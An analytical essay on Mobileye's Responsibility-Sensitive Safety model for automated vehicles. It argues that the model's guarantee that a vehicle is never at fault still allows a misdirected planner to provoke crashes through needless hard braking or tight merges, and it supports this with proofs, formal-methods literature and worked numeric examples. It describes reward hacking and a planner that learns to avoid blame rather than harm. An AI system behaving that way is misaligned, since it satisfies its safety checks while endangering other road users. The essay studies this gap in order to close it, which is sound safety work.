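# Provoked collisions in which the automated vehicle is formally not at fault

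## What a guarantee of "not at fault" covers

A driver can cause a crash without being blamed for it. Commonly, a car brakes hard and needlessly on a clear road, the car behind runs into it, and the driver behind is held responsible because he should have left more room. Designers of automated vehicles have adopted this way of assigning blame. In 2017 Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model that a manufacturer can use to prove that its vehicle will never be responsible for causing a collision. The proof does not cover collisions for which somebody else is responsible, which can hurt people just as badly.

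When a vehicle's software is working towards an uneventful trip, that gap comes mostly from other people's mistakes. But software with the wrong goal could make the vehicle stop needlessly again and again, or at the worst moments, and each time the driver behind would be at fault.

### The planner and the layer beneath it

Engineers usually split automated driving into sensing the surroundings, planning what to do next (such as changing lanes or overtaking a car), and acting on that plan through steering, throttle and brake. The software that does the planning is called the planner, and the automated vehicle whose behaviour is in question is called the ego vehicle. Planners now often contain large learned models, and nobody can predict what such a model will do in every situation.

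Test driving does not settle the matter either. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which introduced RSS, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. They estimated that demonstrating this on the road would take about thirty billion miles, and that changing a single line of planning code would mean starting again. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports a driverless total of more than 200 million miles, which is under one per cent of that distance.

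Many designers therefore put a safety envelope under the planner, a layer that overrides any command that would break a fixed set of safety rules. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes a standard form of it, the simplex architecture. A complicated controller drives the vehicle and handles comfort, progress and fuel use as well as safety. A decision module monitors the traffic and, when a safety rule is about to be broken, hands control to a much simpler controller that carries out a safe reaction, typically braking. The complicated controller takes over again if the safe margin is restored. The system's safety then depends on the decision module and the simple controller, which are easier to analyse, and the complicated controller can remain a black box.

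The envelope has to hold even when the planner is wrong. If the guarantee depended on the planner behaving correctly, engineers would again have to verify the planner. But as long as no safety rule is about to be broken, the vehicle carries out the planner's choice, whatever the reason for it.

Several companies use or offer layers of this general kind. Waymo has an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and serves as a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, explained in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and a car in traffic can't retry after an error. (Waymo also has a commercial reason to make the point, since rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are pursuing single networks that go from sensor data straight to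 steering.) Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, gives the planner advice about the scene while formal safety layers govern safety-critical control. According to Kani in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the driver-assistance system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI driver alongside a classical safety stack.

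These layers are not interchangeable. Waymo's is itself AI-based, so Hasuo's argument about simple, analysable parts does not directly apply to it. Waymo's layer also steps in when a path "risks a collision", a broader trigger than responsibility, with no mention of blame. An envelope need not be about responsibility, but RSS is because of what a single car can promise.

### Why the guarantee is about responsibility

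No envelope can guarantee that a vehicle on a public road will never crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a highway. If one of them swerves into it, the surrounded car can do nothing to prevent the collision. They write that forbidding a car ever to be in that position would amount to "staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also describes avoiding every situation in which others could hit the car as neither possible nor meaningful.

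Designers have to make reasonable assumptions about other road users, and some crashes will happen because someone violates them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) illustrates the problem with assuming the worst by considering a vehicle that must never, anywhere, hit the car it is following. That vehicle would have to allow for the strongest brakes on any vehicle in the world, so it would stay so far back that it held up traffic and annoyed the people behind.

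RSS takes its assumptions from the duty of care, the principle in tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that a person must use reasonable care when doing things that could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to interpret that duty in a way that agrees with human judgement, leaves a car agile enough to be useful, and allows a proof that the car complies. They also wanted there to be no accidents if everyone complied, and *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) describes the rules that way. Universal compliance fails with human drivers on the road, and Hasuo calls zero accidents an unrealistic hope. The remaining guarantee for a single vehicle is that it is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the principles. Manufacturers have their own reason to like such a guarantee because, as Hasuo notes, a vague boundary of responsibility exposes them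 to liabilities they cannot foresee.

One could read the duty of care as a duty not to affect other road users, so that a car changes lanes only into a gap where nobody else has to adjust. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want vehicles to be agile, and they reject this reading as over-cautious because such a car would block traffic. A vehicle under RSS may therefore make other drivers slow down and give it room, and it depends on them to do so competently.

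### The five rules

RSS starts from five rules of common sense, which Mobileye also explains for a general audience.

1. Do not hit the car in front. Leave enough room to stop if it suddenly brakes, as learner drivers do when they count two seconds.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. Keep a safe distance sideways as well as lengthwise.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. Having priority is no licence to drive into somebody who ignores it.
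4. Be careful where visibility is poor. A child may step out from behind a parked car.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must, even if that means crossing a lane line.

The model turns these into distances and required reactions. A road user who does not react as required before a collision is formally responsible for it.

None of the five rules plainly forbids a driver in front from braking without a reason. The rule about the car in front makes whoever is behind responsible for leaving room. The rule about avoidable crashes comes closest to a general duty to prevent harm, but Mobileye presents it as a rule for a vehicle that is suddenly put in danger and must get clear if it can do so without hitting anyone else. It is much less clear that the rule also covers a vehicle that created the danger.

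### Misdirected planners and provoked collisions

A misdirected planner pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The cause may be a programming error, tampering or bad training. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a form of the training problem called reward hacking, in which learning systems find an effective but unintended way to earn reward, often by optimising an objective exactly as its designers wrote it. Suppose designers penalise a planner for every second in which another car follows too closely. Tapping the brakes makes most followers drop back, so a planner trained on that penalty might learn to tap them constantly, even though nobody intended any harm.

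Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who proposed RSS, recognized that odd driving can be dangerous through its effect on other people. In arguing against relying on simulators, they imagine a new driving policy that very rarely performs a "weird action that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident", which a simulator could easily miss. They do not discuss who would be responsible for such an accident. Phil Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* comes closer to the present concern. It suggests that machine learning could become good at avoiding blame, so that crashes blamed on automated vehicles fall while total harm does not.

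A provoked collision is a crash that the ego vehicle's conduct makes likely but for which it is not responsible under the model. In the simpler form, another road user strikes the ego vehicle, as in the needless stop. In the other form, a contact-free crash, the collision is between other road users and the ego vehicle touches no one. For example, the ego vehicle brakes, the car behind it stops in time, and a third car runs into that one. The form affects who bears the harm. If the ego vehicle is struck, it is damaged and its passengers may be hurt. After a contact-free crash, it may drive on undamaged, without its operator knowing that anything happened.

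Mobileye's chief executive raised a case of this sort within months of the model's publication. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, a reply to questions about RSS, Shashua (2017) describes an aggressive merge that makes the car behind brake, swerve into another lane and cause a collision there. He calls this an example of the "butterfly effect", a harmless-looking action that ends in catastrophe, and says that a useful model must be provably free of it. The original paper uses the phrase more narrowly, for an innocent-seeming action that later leads to an accident "of the agent's fault". If the driver who swerved is at fault in Shashua's example, a model could exclude the narrower effect completely and still allow the merge.

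Shashua also mentioned a possible addition to the model, "blame transitivity", which would make whoever starts a chain of events responsible for every incident in it. He was considering a different problem, whether a vehicle may avoid one crash by causing a less serious one, and he and his co-authors left the addition out.

### Responsible, at fault, or a cause

Judging RSS requires distinguishing three ideas that people confuse in everyday speech. Formal responsibility depends on whether a road user failed to react as the model's rules require. Legal fault is a court's finding, or an insurer's working assumption, under local law. Causal contribution depends on what would have happened otherwise, for example whether there would have been a crash if the car had not braked.

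Formal responsibility under RSS often matches legal fault, since RSS is meant to formalise a legal duty, but Shashua's examples show that the two can differ. A vehicle with a green light that drives into a car blocking the junction is at fault under RSS, even if the other driver ran a red light and a court might put much of the blame on him. RSS also allows a vehicle to cross a solid line to escape a collision, although this breaks traffic law. Legal fault can also be shared. Koopman points out that several road users may contribute to one crash and that US states differ in how they apportion blame. The presumption that the rear driver is at fault can also be rebutted.

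Causal contribution is wider than either, and American safety regulators already use it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the federal highway safety agency's instruction on reporting crashes of automated vehicles, counts a vehicle as involved if it physically hits another road user or if it contributes, or is alleged to contribute, to another vehicle's impact "by steering, braking, acceleration, or other operational performance". The definition therefore includes crashes in which the automated vehicle touches nothing, and it applies regardless of fault. Investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines serious transport accidents, are likewise not meant to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame", according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 49.831.4 Nature of investigation*.

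The RSS paper does not always separate causing an accident from being responsible for one. It describes the goal as a vehicle careful enough never to be "part of the *cause* of an accident", and able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Taken causally, that goal would rule out the needless stop. But the paper sets out to prove a weaker claim, about responsibility as its own rules define it. Shashua rejects the idea that RSS exists to make manufacturers immune to liability, and he writes that human judgement includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". There is no reason to doubt him, but an envelope enforces only its rules, and the purpose behind them does not constrain a planner with a different goal.

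If the proofs are right, an ego vehicle with perfect sensors and a flawless envelope that never breaks an RSS rule is formally responsible for no crashes, whatever its planner does. Does this also establish a harm bound, meaning a guaranteed limit on the injury and damage that follow from the vehicle's behaviour, whoever is to blame?

An automated vehicle that is guaranteed not to be at fault can still provoke collisions if the rules permit manoeuvres that make a crash more likely and real drivers sometimes respond badly to them. We can work out by logic whether the rules permit such manoeuvres, but we need experiments and crash records to learn how often drivers respond badly. Ordinary driving may be a poor guide to that rate. An ordinary planner encounters other people's mistakes as often as they happen to occur, whereas a misdirected one could brake just when the driver behind is too close.

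## What Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proves

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define their terms precisely enough to determine whether the RSS rules permit manoeuvres that make a crash more likely. They start with a formula for a safe following distance, use that distance to define danger, and derive each road user's duties from that definition.

### The safe distance

Picture two cars in one lane, driving the same way. The rear car is at a safe distance if it can stop without touching the front car even in a bad case: the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, the rear car happens to be speeding up at that moment, and it then brakes only moderately. The shortest such distance is

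d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B)

with these symbols:

- v and u are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the longest that the rear car may take before it starts to brake.
- a is the strongest acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- b is the braking that the rear car must at least achieve afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

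During the response time, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then needs another (v + aρ)² / 2b to stop. The front car travels u² / 2B while it brakes, so the formula subtracts that distance. If the front car is much faster, the result can be negative, and the safe distance is then zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to settle the values in discussion with regulators. Hasuo quotes an example set, with a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. With those values, two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) need about 70 metres between them, mostly because the rear car's braking value is half the front car's.

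Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 metres at this speed. *ScenePilot* (2026), which describes RSS as widely adopted, calls the safe distances intentionally conservative. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved in *Slow Down, Move Over* that if the cars start even slightly closer together than the formula requires, some behaviour within the stated limits ends in a crash. Both descriptions are right, because the formula gives the exact minimum for the worst case, which is rare. A driver who follows at 25 metres will usually avoid a crash, even though he is closer than the formula's safe distance the whole time.

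### Danger, response and responsibility

There is also a safe sideways distance. It must be large enough to leave a small gap if both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake their sideways movement.

A situation is dangerous when two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways. One unsafe distance is not enough, because cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthwise and cars in a queue are always too close sideways. The danger threshold is the moment when the current danger began. It matters because the duties depend on which distance became unsafe last. They concern speed and braking if a car has been closing in on the one ahead, and sideways movement if two neighbouring cars have been drifting together.

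These duties are the proper response. For two cars driving the same way in one lane, they are:

- The rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time. After that it must brake by at least b until the distance is safe again.
- The front car must not brake harder than B.

In the sideways case, both cars have to stop moving towards each other once the response time is over. Whoever fails to do this before a collision is responsible for it, and that can be both parties.

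The same reasoning applies to pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light. If an approaching car is far enough away to stop, it must brake, even if its light is green. If the car is already too close to stop and hits the pedestrian, it is not responsible.

Shashua reports that Mobileye compared this definition with common-sense judgements of blame, using an official American typology of six million crashes. It found no conflict in any of the 37 scenarios, which cover 99.4 per cent of those crashes. This is useful evidence about the crashes human drivers usually have, but it reveals little about a planner that brakes when no ordinary driver would. The comparison also tests only whether RSS assigns blame to the right party, not how many people get hurt.

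### Why a car that responds properly does not hit the car ahead

The central proof concerns the rear car, and Hasuo gives a clean version of it. Suppose the rear car is at a safe distance when it begins its proper response. The rear car's behavior during the response time and the front car's behavior throughout can vary. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a* for the whole response time while the front car brakes at *B* until it stops. If the cars do not touch in that case, they do not touch in any other.

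The gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so only those two moments need checking. This is because b is smaller than B, so the rear car loses speed more slowly than the front car. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops, and the gap shrinks until then. If it is never faster, the gap never shrinks. At the start there is a gap by assumption. By the time the rear car stops, it has travelled its response and braking distances, and the front car has travelled u² / 2B. The safe distance is the difference between these, so if the initial gap was larger than that, some of it remains.

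This covers a single dangerous episode. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to a whole journey by induction, which means proving that a property holds at the start and that, if it holds at one stage, it also holds at the next. The cars start at a safe distance and cannot collide while the distance stays safe. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car responds properly, and the episode ends when the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped short of the front car. In either case the cars have not collided, and the same argument applies to the next episode.

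The proof also gives a practical check on a planner's commands. At each time step, the planner may issue any command that will leave a safe distance at the next step, even if the front car brakes at full strength during that step. If there is no such command, the car brakes. The check only needs to look one step ahead because the car can still brake to get back to safety.

The proof does not cover some events. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly. A more ordinary example is the front car crashing into something, since a collision stops a car faster than its brakes can.

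Apart from such cases, the result guarantees that the car behind will not hit the car in front, however often or suddenly the front driver brakes. This protects an automated vehicle that follows an erratic human driver. When the automated vehicle is the erratic one, the human driver behind it is protected only if he keeps the distance and reacts within the time that the formula assumes.

### One compliant car and a road full of them

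If every car on a multi-lane road responds properly at all times, there are no collisions. To prove this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues repeat the induction for each pair of cars, now including sideways movement. They add that a car's duties towards its neighbours never conflict, so it can meet all of them at once.

In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) prove a lemma that there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the rules. They assume, but do not prove, that all vehicles do comply. They argue that this assumption is realistic because the rules are simple enough to impose through contracts and standards, and a safety architecture can enforce them. Pedestrians need only follow mild rules, such as not jumping onto a highway.

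Full compliance with the RSS rules is plausible for a fleet of automated vehicles, but *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules exactly at all times. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later Mobileye proposal, would bring human drivers closer to compliance by building RSS-based braking into ordinary cars. The proposal's guarantees also depend on everyone complying, and drivers who wanted full control could switch the system off.

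*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) states that in RSS "the rules always apply to all vehicles". An operator, however, controls only its own vehicles. If only the ego vehicle complies, it still won't run into a car that it follows at a safe distance, and it is never formally responsible for a crash.

Taken alone, that second guarantee is empty. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) writes the definitions out formally and observes that the guarantee is obvious. RSS defines the responsible party as one that broke the rules, so a car that follows them cannot be responsible. The same would be true of any rules. The paper also points out that a policy that restricted nothing would blame nobody and would not prevent any accidents.

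The definition is substantive because it also ensures that every collision has at least one responsible party. When nothing blocks the view, two road users who both respond properly cannot collide. So if the ego vehicle complies and is still hit, the other party must have made a mistake.

The RSS guarantee limits how often a compliant car can crash, but the limit depends on how often other drivers make mistakes. If the drivers behind never made mistakes, the ego vehicle could brake at any time without being hit. If they fail to stop once in every thousand sudden stops, a thousand such stops will lead to about one collision on average, and RSS does not cap the number of stops. The guarantee is weaker still when the ego vehicle provokes a crash between two other cars without touching either. At least one of those two cars must have broken a rule, but the analysis does not examine the ego vehicle's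 conduct because it was not part of the collision.

Mobileye's forecast has the same limit. Shashua expects a thousandfold improvement on human drivers in "collisions caused by a properly engineered AV", which would not necessarily include provoked collisions.

### What the front car owes the car behind

When a following car gets too close, nearly all the duties fall on its driver. In Strauss and Mitsch's formal version, the car in front may brake at any rate up to B, whether or not the distance between the cars is safe. Hasuo describes B as the maximum emergency braking rate, so these basic duties allow the car in front to make a full emergency stop even when the road ahead is empty and another car is a few metres behind.

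Under RSS, the car in front can share the duty to avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a stationary car that suddenly reverses fast towards a parking space, so that the car behind runs into it. They treat the two as driving towards each other, so both have to brake, and the one going against the direction of the lane has to brake harder. Two cars that drift together from neighbouring lanes also share the duty. But when both cars are moving forward in one lane, only the rear car has to make room. Similarly, at a junction, a vehicle with priority may be allowed to drive normally while the other brakes.

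The paper's first remark explains why a car has no duty towards the vehicle behind it. If a car has one vehicle close ahead and another close behind, its duty towards the vehicle ahead is to brake. A duty towards the vehicle behind would require it not to brake, and it could not do both. Under the existing rules, each basic duty either limits acceleration or requires braking, lengthwise or sideways, so a car with many neighbours can satisfy them all by obeying the strictest in each direction.

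Because duties never conflict, the ego vehicle can also check each neighbour separately, so ten neighbours take only ten checks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation, with the ego vehicle at the centre and a line to every other road user. If duties could conflict, the software would have to consider the neighbours together, along with how each might react to the rest, and the number of combinations would grow very quickly. Searching all possible futures is infeasible, because an action now might lead to an accident ten minutes later.

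The remark is a good argument against an absolute duty towards the car behind, but it doesn't show that a model must permit needless hard braking. The conflict arises only when something ahead requires the car to brake. A model could include a weaker duty, not to brake hard in front of a close follower unless another rule requires it. The drawback is that whether a car may brake would then depend on the whole scene rather than on one pair of cars at a time. But Haydon and colleagues mention their earlier work on arranging RSS rules in a hierarchy, and RSS already includes a duty that involves more than one neighbour at once.

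### The duty of extra evasive effort

That duty is Definition 13 of the paper, the formal version of the rule that you must avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. It is the model's best reply to the charge that it only avoids blame. Shashua's statement that human judgement includes avoiding accidents has a counterpart here in the mathematics, because the definition obliges a car to make up for somebody else's mistake. It applies when three conditions hold:

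1. The ego vehicle and another road user are in a dangerous situation.
2. The other road user has failed to respond properly since the danger began.
3. The ego vehicle has a legal evasive manoeuvre available.

An evasive manoeuvre is a planned path over a fixed period. The ego vehicle assumes that the other road user will keep the same acceleration or braking until it stops. On that assumption, the path must avoid a collision and end outside danger. "Legal" here means legal under RSS, not under traffic law. The manoeuvre must begin in a way that respects the ego vehicle's basic duties towards everyone else, and stay within the usual limits on acceleration and braking.

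Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a red car that drifts towards a yellow one and fails to correct itself. The yellow car has met its basic duty by keeping to its lane, but it must still brake or move over if that will prevent the crash. It may not choose a smaller crash over a bigger one. Shashua's reason is that judgements of severity are subjective and can miss something important, such as a baby in the back seat of the other car.

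The definition partly covers provoked collisions. The informal rule left it unclear whether a vehicle that created the danger must also help avoid the crash, but the formal version makes no exception for such a vehicle. A tailgater who stays too close without braking is failing to respond properly, which satisfies the second condition. Read literally, the definition therefore requires a tailgated car to pull away or change lanes if either would restore a safe situation, and stopping needlessly in front of the tailgater would breach it. A safety envelope that strictly enforced this would rule out some of the crudest provocations.

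It would miss others because the duty can begin too late. If the follower is at a safe distance when the ego vehicle starts to brake, there is no danger yet, so the duty does not apply. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the follower still has his response time, during which he may even accelerate within the limit without breaking a rule. By the time he has plainly failed to brake, the ego vehicle may be too slow to get away. If no legal manoeuvre is left, the duty lapses, whether the cause was bad luck or the planner's own choice of place and moment.

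The duty also covers only collisions that would involve the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes for no reason and the car behind stops in time. The driver behind has responded properly, so the second condition is not met and the ego vehicle owes that driver no extra effort. Even if a third car is about to hit the second car, the definition does not require the ego vehicle to move forward and make room.

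### Crashes that the ego vehicle is not part of

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a case where the road user who created the danger escapes the crash. A yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance and the same speed. A blue car is stopped in the lane ahead of the red car, hidden from the yellow car. The red car swerves around the blue car at the last moment. The yellow car must swerve too if it can, but if another car is beside it, it hits the blue car.

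They do not hold the yellow car responsible. It is allowed to assume that the red car is responding properly to whatever is ahead, because otherwise it would always have to leave room for a hidden stationary obstacle, which would make normal highway driving impossible. The red car broke the rules by coming too close to the blue one. But it was not in the accident, and they write that "it is not clear if we can blame it", so the crash has no clear responsible party.

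The theorem about universal compliance still holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show by a further induction, this time on the distance between road users, that if everyone complies, they all behave as though they could see each other. A compliant red car would have braked for the blue car, and the yellow car would have braked behind it.

An ego vehicle with a working envelope also could not do what the red car did, because the envelope would make it brake. The example shows that RSS assigns responsibility by examining the parties to a collision, so someone who triggers a crash without being part of it is hard to classify. The red car did break a rule, but a front car whose needless braking leads to a collision further back may not have broken any. Blame transitivity, the addition that Shashua considered and left out, could assign blame to both cars.

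RSS contains one duty not to make things too hard for others. A vehicle that other road users can't yet see must keep its speed reasonable, so that they have time to react when it appears. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore accept that a car can create an unreasonable situation for someone else, but they don't extend the idea to needless braking in plain sight.

The RSS paper warns of a "weird action" that confuses human drivers. A simulator may miss such an action, but RSS does not describe how confused people behave any better. It specifies how drivers ought to respond. If a permitted but strange manoeuvre confuses a driver and he fails to brake, the accident can still happen, and under RSS he is responsible for it.

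### What later formal work found

The original proofs are pen-and-paper arguments. Other researchers have since restated parts of them in formal languages, both to find hidden assumptions and to let a computer check each step.

Roohi and colleagues found several inconsistencies in the text they examined. Under its rules, a rear car that had stopped in a dangerous situation could never move forward again, and a front car that had stopped could never slow down again after setting off. The current wording ends the rear car's duty to brake once the distance is safe. A deeper problem is that the safe-distance formula allows time for a car to react but assumes that the car knows everyone's current position and speed, while real sensors and computers lag slightly. Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars applying the original formula to outdated information would crash. Two cars might also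 disagree about when the danger began, so the researchers left open whether every crash would still have a responsible party.

Strauss and Mitsch later strengthened the basic collision proof using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. They proved lengthwise safety for cars driving in the same direction and in opposite directions. Their model allows each car any behaviour within the RSS limits, so the proof covers any planner that stays within them. They left the sideways case for future research because their lengthwise argument does not allow for a car changing direction without stopping first, as it can when moving sideways.

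Haydon and colleagues extended formal proofs to a car turning across oncoming traffic at a junction, using an algorithm that works out the safety condition automatically. They also mention that in the driving simulator CARLA, an autopilot using a published library of RSS rules behaved dangerously at an intersection, because the library essentially applied the rule for cars following each other in a lane. Knowing that a vehicle uses RSS is therefore not enough to know which situations its rules cover.

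The claim about responsibility has much weaker formal support than the claim about collisions. Hasuo proves a theorem that a car following another in a single lane avoids a crash. He also argues that the rear car acts responsibly, but he says this is not a theorem in the rigorous sense, because nobody has formally defined the five common-sense rules. He reasons that the rules about the car ahead and about avoidable crashes follow from the safety proof, and that the other three do not apply to this scenario. But the scenario has only two cars, with the automated one at the back, so his argument cannot show that the automated car brakes responsibly towards a car behind it.

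Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined that omission. They translated part of RSS into a deontic logic, a logic for reasoning about obligations and permissions. In their examples, a driver can help cause a crash between others by braking repeatedly, which can lead to a collision further back, or by suddenly cutting across two lanes and startling somebody into hitting another car.

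In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic, an agent deliberately brings something about if its action guarantees the outcome and the outcome was not already inevitable. An agent refrains from something by making sure that it does not bring it about, so refraining from refraining is the same as doing the thing. Because RSS checks only pairs that include the ego vehicle, they take it to permit a car not to refrain from facilitating a crash between two others, which in their logic amounts to permission to facilitate the crash. They call this clearly undesirable and conclude that RSS needs refining to account for longer-range interactions in traffic.

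The conclusion depends less on the formal logic than it seems to. The important premise, that crashes between other cars are no concern of the ego vehicle, comes from the paper's own remarks on pairwise checking. The formal notion of bringing something about is also stronger than the examples support, because repeated braking makes a crash further back more likely without guaranteeing it. This does little to defend RSS, since its pairwise checks ignore crashes between two other cars, whether certain or merely probable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also left out the rule about avoidable crashes, which they found too vague to formalise. Adding Definition 13 would not have changed their conclusion, because it applies only to collisions that involve the ego vehicle.

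## How a compliant vehicle can lead others to crash

The basic duties in RSS let a front car brake at any rate up to B at any time, even on an empty road. A simple example with two cars and round numbers shows how this can endanger a driver who follows at an ordinary distance.

### A needless stop at 20 m/s

Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or about 45 mph) in the same lane, with the ego vehicle in front. The assumed values are a response time of 1 second, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², a minimum braking of 4 m/s² and a maximum braking of 8 m/s². Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the suggested settings of a software library for RSS, describes the braking values as a rule of thumb from German driving schools.

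The follower covers 21 metres during his response time and another 60.5 metres while braking from 22 m/s. The ego vehicle needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the follower is instead 30 metres back, the gap is 1.5 seconds at this speed. He is alert, reacts after 1 second without having sped up, and brakes at 4 m/s². He travels 20 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking, so he needs 70 metres to stop.

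- If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 50 metres. The follower has 30 + 50 = 80 metres and stops with 10 to spare.
- If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it travels 25 metres. The follower has only 55, and he hits the stationary ego vehicle at about 11 m/s (39 km/h).

The crash occurs once the ego vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s². The following driver could still avoid it by braking at 5.7 m/s² or more, but only if he reacts within a second. If he takes 1.5 seconds, he has to match the ego vehicle's 8 m/s² exactly. If he takes 2 seconds, he would need more than 13 m/s², but Intel puts the limit for modern cars at about 12.

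The basic duties permit both stops. According to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, the front car in crashes of this type has "the liberty to brake up to the maximum braking force", and the rear car is to blame. The follower was less than 56.5 metres behind and was not braking to restore that distance, so he was breaking a rule before the ego vehicle slowed down.

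The duty of extra evasive effort complicates this, since read literally it requires a tailgated vehicle to pull away if it can. In the example, the ego vehicle could restore a safe distance by accelerating at 2 m/s² for about three seconds, to 26 m/s, if the road ahead were clear. But it would have to do the same for nearly every vehicle that came up behind it, and would often exceed the speed limit in doing so. Manufacturers seem unlikely to build such a vehicle. Mobileye mentions no such effort by the front car when it discusses these crashes, and its examples of evasive effort concern vehicles that cut in or drift out of their lane.

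### How closely people follow

A follower at 30 metres is typical. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification and Calibration of Microscopic Traffic Simulation* (2024) analysed more than 1,600 hours of car-following by 1,738 American drivers on freeways. At speeds between 35 and 50 mph, the median gap was 30.6 metres, and 90 per cent of gaps were under 55.8 metres and so shorter than the safe distance in the example. Intel suggests stricter values for human drivers, with a response time of 2 seconds and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s². These would raise the safe distance to 113 metres, and 99 per cent of the recorded gaps were under 84 metres.

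The American figures cover only drivers who stayed behind the same car for at least ten seconds, by day and in good weather. Drivers under 25 are heavily over-represented. German figures are similar for busy lanes. German Insurers Accident Research's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024) used drones to measure the time between vehicles. In the left lane of two-lane stretches, more than 60 per cent of gaps were under 2 seconds and 28 per cent were under 1 second. In the right lane, 23 per cent were under 2 seconds.

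*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) gives a much lower figure, with drivers on a German road lacking a safe distance only about 8 per cent of the time. That is a share of all driving time, including time with nobody close ahead. The figure also depends on the braking values chosen to define a safe distance, but that choice doesn't affect whether the follower at 30 metres hits the car in front.

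Keeping a long gap does not fully protect a follower either. In Virginia Tech's 100-car study (2005), 86 per cent of drivers who ran into the car ahead had been more than 2 seconds behind it when the trouble began, and inattention contributed to 93 per cent of the crashes. There were only 14 such crashes, all into a car that had stopped, but arithmetic supports the same conclusion. A driver 56.5 metres behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has about 1.6 seconds to react if he brakes at 4 m/s², and 2.8 seconds if he brakes at 8. If he looks at his phone for three seconds, he crashes, even though his distance counts as safe under RSS.

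### Merging with nothing to spare

When the ego vehicle changes lanes in front of another car, the rule against reckless cut-ins requires it to leave that car a safe distance, and it is responsible for any crash that results from leaving less. If it leaves exactly the safe distance and the other driver still runs into it, Mobileye attributes the crash to something like inattention, and the other driver is responsible.

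This rule is strict by human standards. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* found that about a quarter of lane changes, in both German and Chinese data, did not leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind. At one site in the *Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways*, where traffic averaged 26 m/s, a lane change cut the following driver's median time gap from 2.81 seconds to 1.17. With the example's parameters, RSS would require about 3.2 seconds there.

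A compliant merge is also harmless if the ego vehicle then keeps driving. If it merges at 10 m/s ahead of a car doing 20 m/s, it must leave a gap of 75 metres, which gives the other driver six seconds before he must brake. The merge becomes dangerous if the ego vehicle brakes hard immediately afterwards, which it is allowed to do because it is now the front car. The driver behind, who did not choose the gap, then has the same 1.6 seconds as before.

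Extra evasive effort helps only a little, because the duty starts only after the other driver's 1-second response time, which leaves about half a second before moderate braking can no longer save him. The rule against causing unreasonable situations does not apply, since it limits the speed of vehicles that others cannot yet see.

Much therefore depends on the response time that regulators choose, but people do not really have a fixed one. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) argues that drivers respond to how fast the vehicle ahead grows in their view. A reaction that looks late may be a fairly quick response to a late cue. An unusual or hard-to-read manoeuvre could then produce slower reactions than the figure in the formula, even if nobody is careless in the ordinary sense.

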